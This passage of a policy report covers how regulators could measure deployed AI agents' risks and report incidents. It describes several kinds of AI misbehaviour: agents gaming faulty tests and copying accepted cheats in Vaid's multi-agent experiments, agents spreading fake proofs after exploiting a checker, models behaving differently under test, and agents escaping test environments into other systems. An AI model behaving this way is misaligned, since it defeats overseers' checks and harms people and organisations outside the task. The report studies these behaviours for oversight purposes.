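Agent makers should report the number and value of hard-to-undo actions per user per week, as well as their share of all tool calls, because the share alone can mislead. If an agent makes 10 payments in 1,000 tool calls, the share is 1%. If the next version reads twice as many web pages before making the same 10 payments, the share falls to about 0.5%.

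Someone also has to decide which actions count, and that choice can greatly change the total. Uber's assault total, for example, changed about eightfold depending on which categories were included. A regulator could write a short list itself, covering payments, messages to outsiders, deletions without a backup, publishing, and agreeing to contracts.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Within a week of Muse's launch, Meta had to get Stripe, which processes Muse's purchases, to raise credit limits. Plaid, which connects apps to customers' bank accounts, told Meta that it had not seen such activity on any other service, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Testing Muse on its own would not have revealed this strain on its payment suppliers, because the strain came from the number of people who signed up.

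Bitcoin users came to depend on the exchange Mt. Gox to hold their coins, and AI agents are acquiring custodians too. Dots can sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's own password manager, so OpenAI holds its customers' passwords. The parallel is imperfect, since a customer can change a stolen password but cannot recover a stolen coin. Tool directories, the catalogues from which users add abilities to an agent, are another such intermediary, and a malicious entry in a popular directory could reach everyone who installs it.

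A useful indicator is the share of agent activity that would stop if the largest supplier failed. A regulator has to calculate it separately for models, directories and payment services, because a market with many agent brands can still depend on one supplier. If ten agents each have a tenth of the market but eight run on the same model, an outage of that model stops 80% of the activity.

The three leading models in ShellBench were within 1.1 percentage points of one another, so a business that changed its model might lose little quality. Changing the whole agent is probably harder. OpenAI advertises that Dots learn what matters to their users, so a user who leaves may have to teach a new agent from the beginning. Regulators could measure how hard it is to switch by asking a sample of businesses to run one day's work through a second supplier and recording what broke.

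Meta may also gain influence over sellers. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, and it is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how personal agents deal with companies' agents. Depending on who controls it, that standard could make suppliers easier to replace or keep Meta as an intermediary in every sale.

### Many agents working together

Agents increasingly read and reuse one another's work, and testing one agent alone cannot reveal the effects of these interactions. The Facebook experiments had the same limitation because they changed one user's feed at a time.

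The most detailed experiments on agents in groups are by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, which means committing the design, sample size and predictions to writing before running each one. They worked like this:

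1. An agent receives a programming problem and some tests that its code should pass. One test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it.
2. The instructions forbid the agent to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. If the task is impossible, the agent should stop and explain why.
3. An honest agent submits correct code and fails, or reports the faulty test. A cheating agent makes the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returns the wrong answer it expects.
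4. In a team, agents can open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions the record marks each submission as accepted or rejected. Software assigns the mark according to the faulty tests, so it accepts cheats and rejects honest work.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
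| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256, at least one neighbour cheated | 44% |
| Network of 256, no neighbour cheated | 2% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

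Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also supplies a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, so acceptance does affect copying. But the rate was still high, even though those agents had little reason to think that anyone approved.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the record showed one cheater and no marks, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

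The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it was shown an accepted cheat, but with that many trials, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a regulator should not assume that one company's models are immune.

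In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted honest ones. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no marks. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% where the honest agents posted warnings.

The network result is weaker evidence than the team results. All the networks used copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Cheating spread on only one programming problem. In the third of network sessions that used a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also did not randomly assign agents to the groups behind the 44% and 2% figures. After the first round, an agent had a cheating neighbour because cheating had already spread to its part of the network. The total of 20,111 counts an agent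 again in each round, so there were fewer separate agents.

Even so, the experiments show that agents can break a rule in a group when the same model, working alone, mostly follows it. A developer who has tested only single agents does not know how they will behave in a team. The experiments did not measure how often this happens in deployed systems. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Real teams may cheat less, because people review some of the work and well-run projects keep some of their tests hidden, or more, because a shared code library can expose thousands of agents to one cheat instead of six.

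Cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheat. Google DeepMind researchers had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a hole in the software that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak, though some agents audited the fakes and complained. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds that outside the laboratory, too, agents that behave safely alone often don't in groups.

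The indicator can follow Vaid's comparison. Whenever an agent breaks a rule, its operator records whether it had read another agent's output that broke the same rule. The regulator then compares how often agents that had read such output break the rule with how often other agents do. A large gap would justify an experiment, though it could also arise because both agents faced the same badly written task. The regulator could also track a simpler number, the share of the text agents read that other agents wrote. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that interactions between agents could outnumber those between people before anyone understands how to make agents' interactions go well.

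### The skill and attention of supervisors

Companies often respond to worries about AI agents by pointing out that a person checks the work. Those checks may become less reliable as people lose practice or stop looking closely. A trial before release measures the checks at their best, because the supervisors are alert and learned the job without the agent. New York's 2016 traffic study had the same weakness, because conditions changed after it took its measurements.

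Evidence on agents is thinner for this property than for any other on the list. The closest is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. When a session ran into trouble, users rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If supervisors lost expertise, they would presumably rescue fewer failing tasks.

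That is an inference, because Anthropic compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose skill declined. A model also judged both the expertise and the success. The gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, so a supervisor could perhaps lose some skill without much harm. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which is good if the code works but also means people get less practice at repairing it.

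Employers could measure the decline by planting known errors in agents' work each year and counting how many the supervisors catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in the catch rate, they need roughly 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² planted errors each year, where *p* is the average rate. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 300 errors. Small companies would have to pool their results to reach that number. Supervisors should also do some work without the agent, because a person can catch obvious errors long after losing the ability to do the job alone.

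### Costs for people who never chose an agent

Tests of AI agents measure whether the user got what they wanted, but not how the agent affected the shop, volunteer or clerk it dealt with. Uber passengers' ratings similarly left out the delay to drivers stuck behind the car.

Two of OpenAI's examples of what Dots can do show where such costs come from. A Dot can watch several websites for suitable apartments. It can also notice that a television has become cheaper since its user bought it and, if the user approves, ask the shop for a refund. If a million agents each checked five property sites every hour, the sites would have to serve 120 million visits a day. Asking for a refund used to take customers some effort, which kept the number of requests down. Some of these costs are fair, since a shop that promises to match prices should expect customers to ask. But Anderson describes an unfair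 case, in which agents pressured an open-source maintainer, someone who looks after free software, to accept malicious code.

Public offices have less room to adapt than shops. Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 objections a month and spends 20 minutes on each, which takes about 333 hours, or the work of two clerks. If agents tripled the number of objections, the office would need six clerks, or a long queue would form. Some of the extra objections would come from people who had previously found the forms too hard, so the office could not simply discard them.

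The indicators are the share of visits, emails and submissions that come from agents, and the staff hours spent handling them. A regulator could collect both from a fixed panel of websites, software projects and offices. Starting now would provide a baseline, which New York's traffic study lacked.

Counting agents depends on recognising them. Robbes and colleagues found many projects with agent files but no signed commits, and suspect that some agent activity is hidden. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which would let an office count their messages as long as the addresses are recognisable. Some retailers and service providers have already banned agents, which gives people a reason to disguise their agents as human users. OpenAI asks websites that want to accept its wallet to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident, which is a little extra work for them.

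### The case that agents are ordinary software

A sceptic can reject most of this list on the grounds that an agent is a program somebody chooses to run, and that contract, consumer and data protection law already determine who pays when it does damage. Existing rules can apply to new technology, as FinCEN's did to Bitcoin exchanges.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than its capabilities and so to set the pace of the transformation. They do not argue that existing law is enough, and they want serious reform of institutions and more work on society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

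The GitHub figures partly support Kapoor and colleagues. Older projects, which have established habits, adopted agents far less than new ones did. But the new projects show how a technology can spread despite slow organisations, because a team that starts with agents has no old routine to change. Muse's 10 million set-ups are weak evidence against Kapoor and colleagues, since trying a free app is easy and three-quarters of the people who set it up do not use it every day.

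The argument that existing law is enough has a larger gap. Theft and fraud were already illegal when cryptocurrency exchanges lost their customers' coins. Those laws allowed the people responsible to be punished once somebody had shown what happened, but they did not require anyone to check that the exchanges still held the coins. A customer whose AI agent overpays a bill has the same problem if the only record of why it did so is on the agent maker's servers.

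The sceptics' best example also supports watching products in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure specific benefits and harms of advanced AI.

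If AI agents spread slowly, the indicators will also change slowly, and regulators will have time to improve them. The main drawbacks of measuring would then be paperwork and some loss of privacy, which is a reason to collect totals instead of individual records wherever totals are enough.

| Property | Closest earlier case | Indicator | Who holds the data now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom users give agents | Feed ranking | Share of actions run without approval, by time since set-up | Agent makers |
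| Payments and actions that are hard to undo | Thefts of bitcoins | Number and value per user per week, and share of tool calls | Agent makers; payment companies for purchases |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Exchange custody | Share of activity that would stop if the largest model, directory or payment service failed | Each supplier, for its own customers |
| Many agents interacting | Ranking's possible effect on what politicians write | Rule-breaking among agents that had seen another agent do it, compared with the rest | Operators, each for its own agents |
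| Supervisors' skill and attention | New York's 2016 traffic study | Share of planted errors caught, repeated yearly | Employers, if they run the test |
| Costs for third parties | Ride-hailing traffic | Agents' share of visits, emails and submissions, and staff hours spent on them | Websites, maintainers and public offices, each for itself |

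## How to collect data on AI agents in use

Companies that run AI agents already monitor them, mainly to check that their own products work. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers to learn how they do it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They sort monitoring into six categories:

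| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does what its makers intended |
| Operations | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether people get good results and can see what the system is doing |
| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
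| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes "human flourishing" |

Many barriers to collecting this data also came up in the workshops. Monitoring costs money, experts are scarce, and competition rewards companies that release quickly. Logs are scattered across systems, no trusted standards exist for collecting them, and collecting them can invade users' privacy. Developers also cannot track how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

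To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues cover only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, economic trends and the diffusion of models, which are the effects at issue here. Dependence on a few suppliers, burdens on people who never chose to use an agent, and interactions between different companies' agents all arise outside any single system. The "large-scale impacts" category comes closest to covering these effects, but the workshop participants had no agreed definition of impact, and incident logs rarely record a harm that is small for each person but affects thousands. A company could monitor all six categories well and never learn that its agents had tripled the number of objections sent to a planning office.

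Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good test results alone are weak evidence of how an agent behaves in use. Regulators need data from real use, which they can get most quickly from the records that suppliers already keep.

### Suppliers' own usage records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives an idea of what these records contain. It reports figures from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its Claude models. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish.

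| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with under 50 sessions | Claude Code | About 20% |
| The same, users with 750 sessions | Claude Code | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts, at around 10 sessions | Claude Code | 5% |
| The same, more experienced users | Claude Code | About 9% |
| Longest runs, late September 2025 | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes |
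| Longest runs, early January 2026 | Claude Code | Over 45 minutes |
| Calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Calls with a person apparently involved | API | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible calls | API | 0.8% |

With full auto-approval, the agent never stops to ask permission. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. "Longest runs" means the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

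The auto-approval figures come close to measuring how much freedom users give their agents, which a regulator would want to know, but they probably overstate how much any one person's trust grows. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show how much their trust grows.

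Anthropic thinks the rise in interruptions means that experienced users have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That may be right, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. It also did not measure how often an interruption came in time to prevent damage.

The API figures have more serious limits. They cover only one supplier, Anthropic, which has no reliable way to join separate API requests into a session and so judged each call in isolation. Forty payments of $50 to the same stranger would look like forty small purchases. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and a cryptocurrency trade in the data may never have taken place.

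Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could and found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% and 80% are probably too high. The 0.8% is so small that labelling errors could change it substantially. If Claude correctly labelled 90% of irreversible calls but also mislabelled 0.5% of reversible ones, the true share would be (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.34%. If it mislabelled no reversible calls but identified only half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

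Only the supplier can produce figures like these, and it decides what to ask and whether to publish. Uber's 2015 study of driver pay also had excellent data and an author with a stake in the results. Anthropic uses its findings to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, a rule that would slow its product. The argument still has some merit, since a person who approves two hundred actions a day is not checking much.

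A regulator could ask the five or six largest suppliers for the same monthly table, with the same definitions. The European Union could start from the measure on monitoring after release in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites. New York got its ride-hailing trip records by making them a condition of a licence, but most agent makers need no licence. Payment companies usually do, so financial regulators could probably ask for data on agents' purchases first.

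### What a million harmless calls would prove

Anthropic did not count how many of the 998,481 calls were harmful. If someone had checked them all and found none, that would rule out common harms, but agents make so many calls that even very rare failures add up.

If each call has a chance *p* of doing harm, the chance that *n* calls include no harmful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*np*). Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no harmful calls. Setting *e*^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 998,481 calls, that is about 3 in a million. If, for illustration, the world's agents made a billion calls a day, up to about 3,000 of those calls could do harm without contradicting the sample.

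| Calls checked, none harmful | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful calls a day, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 in a million | 300,000 |
| 998,481 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

How much 3,000 incidents a day matter depends on the harm each one causes, which could be as minor as a duplicate calendar invitation or as serious as an emptied bank account.

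The calculation also assumes that the software labeling the calls makes no mistakes. If it misses half of the harmful calls, the limit doubles to 6 in a million. If it wrongly flags one harmless call in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms in the sample, so even if it also caught three harmful calls, only 3 of the roughly 103 flags would be correct. The sample also describes only the weeks it came from, and a faulty model update could change the rate overnight.

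Checking 100 million calls would help, but a regulator can do better by choosing which calls to check. At Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, about 8 million of a billion daily calls would be hard to undo. If a supplier checked a random million of those and found no harm, the plausible upper limit would be 3 harmful calls per million, or 24 a day among the 8 million. That is 125 times lower than the limit from finding no harm in a random million of all calls. This method would miss harms that build up from reversible steps, such as an agent leaking a customer list through a series of web searches that each look harmless. Finding those requires checking whole sessions.

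### Public traces

Some evidence needs no supplier's permission. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers an agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending cryptocurrency. Developers publish many of these programs openly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used them to measure what agents can do:

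1. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of agent tools, and found 73,338 possible servers.
2. After removing duplicates, entries that nobody had starred and entries that were not really servers, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.
3. A language model labelled each tool by whether it reads data, reasons about data or takes action.
4. Stein matched the servers to monthly download counts, which existed for 3,854 of them.

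Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and tools with wide powers, such as controlling a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%.

The method can give early warning. For example, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The Institute ran the monitor with the Bank of England, which wants early notice of agents that move money.

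Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, an increase of about 34 times. The total number of public tools grew about 36 times over the same period. Servers and tools are different units, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that payments grew about as fast as everything else.

Downloads are also a loose measure of use. They show that somebody installed a server but not how often its tools were used, so Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool once. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads from one of the two software registries, so a wrong label on one popular server could distort the totals. Human checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, so the labels are decent.

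The larger gap is that the method misses tools that never become public, including companies' private tools and features that a supplier builds into its own agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. Installation data also don't show whether an agent used a browser tool to read the news or to buy a car. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them. Agents already help to write the public ones, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

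Island, a security company, later scanned 475,865 tools, more than Stein found (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). This total cannot simply extend Stein's series because the researchers counted differently. Island flagged nearly half of the server builds for review, but these flags do not confirm any vulnerability.

Employers can look for agents that staff have installed without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that searches for the settings files agents leave on a computer, so it can detect an agent even when it is not running. The evaluated version reads only files in the user's own profile, so it misses tools that a programmer has set up for a single project.

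*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using many more open sources to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. Drawing on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists, it lists 12 kinds of trace and rates each for feasibility and value. Conversation transcripts posted online by users score highly on both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from such posts. Activity at an inhuman pace or around the clock scores low on value because it is easy to fake.

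Posted transcripts can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it happens, because people post the strange ones. Some may also be invented. Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources cannot be used to detect a loss of control in real time and that companies hold many of the most revealing traces. One of their favoured leads is traffic to the few companies that run the leading models, which cloud providers can see but the public cannot. The researchers also had no confirmed loss of control to test their list against.

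Most of this work requires no one's cooperation, as long as GitHub and the registries keep their data open. The owner of any of these sources could close it at will, as Meta did with CrowdTangle.

### Identifiers and activity logs

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents, unlike human employees, can record everything they do, but that outsiders still see little of what they record. Others have no way to recognise an agent, and there is no agreed duty to keep its records.

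*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three measures. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a website, that shows others that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring uses software that tracks an agent as it works and can pause it. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs.

If an agent pays a plumber's invoice twice, the bank sees two payments but cannot tell whether the customer wanted both. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for the customer, sees the invoice, the instructions and the agent's steps, but may not know that the second payment went through. If both payments carry the same identifier, an investigator can match the bank's record to the deployer's and find out why the agent paid again. The identifier would also let Anthropic join separate API requests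 into sessions.

An identifier is useful to a regulator only if it leads to more than a name. Chan and colleagues suggest an "agent card" that could list the underlying model and its test results, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies responsible for it. The card should also give the model's version.

Counting agents is hard because a single episode can involve many AI entities. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one with dozens, including models, running copies, agents and the subagents that agents create. The article's eventual aim is a "thick" identity that ties each agent to a coherent set of goals. A regulator can count the payments agents make without this, as long as each subagent carries the identifier of the agent that started it.

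Standards bodies have begun work on standards for AI agents, but nothing is compulsory in the United States. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, lists an agent standards initiative that NIST launched in February 2026 and a draft technical standard for how agents prove who they are. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a NIST project on identity and permissions took public comments until 2 April 2026. It notes that such frameworks are not binding but often influence supervisors and government buyers. China has standards documents on identity codes for agents. A finished international standard could take years, so a regulator might start with a basic label that means only "an agent sent this" and add detail later.

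The main objection is privacy. If people hand their shopping, correspondence and medical appointments to an agent, a log of its activity records much of their lives. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance, and that watching agents may be easier than watching people because the activity passes through one company. Suppliers have also promised some business customers not to keep logs, though under its 2024 version of that promise Google still kept them for 72 hours.

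Removing names does not solve the privacy problem. A programmer unscrambled New York's anonymised taxi licence numbers within hours. Rao and colleagues pass on a similar warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could reveal its user even if the agent's identifier does not.

Chan and colleagues recommend limiting both the detail and the number of records that anyone can see. On that principle, access to agent data could work in three steps:

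- Totals, such as the number and value of payments per user per week, go to the regulator routinely.
- Records without names go to vetted researchers for a stated question.
- Records with names go to an investigator only for a particular case, after an independent person has approved the request.

A supplier can calculate the totals without storing any conversations. Real-time monitoring doesn't require storing them either, since the software can add each payment to the count and discard the rest of the conversation.

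*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design for a national system in which a person proves their identity once, then links each new agent to it by registering the agent's cryptographic key. The system is meant to let the authorities trace an agent to its owner without every website learning the owner's legal name. It protects owners' privacy from shops and platforms much better than from the state.

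Identifiers and logs depend on deployers, and on the banks, shops and websites that receive agents' requests. They fail where there is no deployer, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave off the identifier and keep no log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments of this kind, but this would miss small ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that laws that select models by the computing power used to train them do not consider what an agent can do or where it works.

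### Comparison groups when a default changes

Usage records show that something changed, but not why. Anthropic's longest agent runs grew longer while its models improved, its product changed and its user base expanded, and the company could not separate these influences. A supplier can separate such influences if it sets up a randomised comparison group before making a change.

A change to Claude Code in August 2026 created a good opportunity to collect data on agents in use. Claude Code had asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. From 14 August, new sessions on three of its paid plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts tool calls by risk) does much of the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users who had set their own default kept it, and that large corporate accounts still had to opt in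 for the time being.

The change also made the number of sessions without manual approval hard to compare over time. Before August, an increase meant that more people had chosen to trust the agent, but afterwards the number mostly reflected the setting they were given. Comparing the paid plans with the corporate accounts would not help much, because large companies do different work and have stricter administrators.

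A proper comparison would have taken four steps:

1. Before the change, pick 2% of accounts at random and leave them on the old default. Everyone in both groups can still switch.
2. Write down in advance what to count, such as files deleted without a backup, messages sent to outsiders and sessions in which the user reverses the agent's work.
3. Compare the groups as originally drawn, including the people who switched.
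4. Continue for at least a year, because people's habits change slowly.

Users who switch away from their default dilute the measured effect, but a researcher can correct for this. Suppose 95% of the new-default group and 25% of the old-default group use auto mode, a difference of 70 percentage points. If users in the new-default group reverse the agent's work in 0.7 more sessions per hundred, dividing by that difference (0.7 ÷ 0.70) gives the effect of auto mode on people who go along with the default, about one extra session per hundred.

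Even a small comparison group can measure fairly common problems. Each group needs about 80,000 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 deleted projects per thousand sessions, and somewhat more because one person's sessions resemble each other. A popular agent could reach that number in days. Detecting a rise from one to two disasters per million sessions would take about 24 million sessions in each group, so comparison groups are poorly suited to the rarest harms.

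These experiments also miss effects on people outside them. If auto mode makes agents send more refund requests, shops receive requests from both groups, so comparing the groups won't show the effect on shops. Agents can also influence one another. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through shared records, so programmers on the same project should be in the same group. The supplier can assign whole companies to one group or the other, which limits this problem but makes the result less precise.

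This method requires the supplier to agree in advance and to maintain an old setting that its engineers would rather retire. Twitter kept a comparison group for years, so this is feasible. But a supplier could easily bias the results by counting only harms it expects to be rare, or by stopping the experiment when the numbers look good. Sending the regulator the list of measures before the change would prevent most of this.

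### Outside researchers and users' own records

Outside access takes longest when it requires a new law. The EU's rules on researchers' access were written for large platforms and search engines, and it is unclear whether they cover an agent that works through a customer's email. Privacy promises and data protection law are also obstacles. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

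Anthropic's privacy constraints kept even its own staff from reading the records behind their study. Outside researchers could write a question, have the supplier run it on the full data, and receive only totals. The supplier would then no longer choose every question, but the totals would not show how often the labels are wrong.

Users can fill that gap. Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for activity logs, so a business can keep its own log without asking Anthropic. If 2,000 volunteers each shared 500 tool calls a week, researchers would have a million calls a week, about the size of Anthropic's sample, with whole sessions intact. They could label some of these sessions by hand and ask Anthropic to run its own labelling software on the same ones. Comparing the two sets of labels would give the error rates needed to correct Anthropic's published totals.

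Users who volunteer their data differ from other users, as the 258 British drivers who shared their Uber data differed from other drivers. Volunteers are probably more careful than average, so their agents may look safer than most. Paying a random sample of users to take part would reduce this bias, though people with sensitive jobs would still tend to refuse.

A second privacy problem is that a volunteer's consent does not cover the other people whose messages appear in the agent's log, such as a friend describing an illness or a colleague complaining about a manager. The safest arrangement is for software on the volunteer's computer to count payments, deletions and approvals, and send researchers only the counts. Researchers would then need a smaller group of volunteers, with stricter safeguards, to check that the software counts correctly.

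Suppliers can obstruct this work by removing the export feature or suspending volunteers' accounts, as Facebook suspended those of the New York University researchers. A regulator could ban such obstruction much sooner than it could build a data access system. Volunteers are also the most practical source of data on people who run downloaded models on their own computers, since no supplier sees that use. However, anyone using such a model for fraud will not volunteer.

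## How to report and investigate AI agent incidents

Usage records can show how often agents act without approval, but rarely why a particular agent did something nobody asked for. Finding out why requires an account from someone who saw the event, and usually an investigation by someone else. In 2026, agents from several leading companies left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of these cases from AI companies, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

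### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

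The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Accidents go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. American aviation therefore answers the main questions about incident reporting twice:

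| Decision | Accidents and serious failures | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious injury, substantial damage and a list of dangerous failures | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe |
| Who reports | The aircraft's operator, by law | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, by choice |
| To whom | The safety board | NASA |
| How fast | Immediately | Within 10 days, to earn protection from penalties |
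| Who investigates | The safety board, which is independent of the FAA | NASA analysts, who may phone the reporter |
| What is published | A full report with the probable cause | Accounts without names |

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA can avoid a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime, though the FAA may still record the violation. Pilots also have a personal interest in safety, since they are on the plane. Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so they can learn from each other's mistakes. Hiding a serious event is also risky, because controllers and radar may have recorded it.

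AI companies lack some of these advantages. Their staff aren't hurt when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. Only a few companies train the leading models, so removing the name from a report may not hide who sent it. The number of voluntary reports also doesn't measure how often something happens, in aviation or anywhere else.

The comparison still supports collecting near misses. Suppose one agent breakout in 500 seriously hurts someone. After 20 breakouts, a system that collects only reports of serious harm would have about a 4% chance of having received one, while a system that also collects near misses could have received 20. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research as precedents for a mandatory AI regime, but would apply it only after deployment. Most of the breakouts that became public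 in 2026 happened during tests.

### Who must report, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on reporting AI incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

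- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
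- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), both laws shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition.

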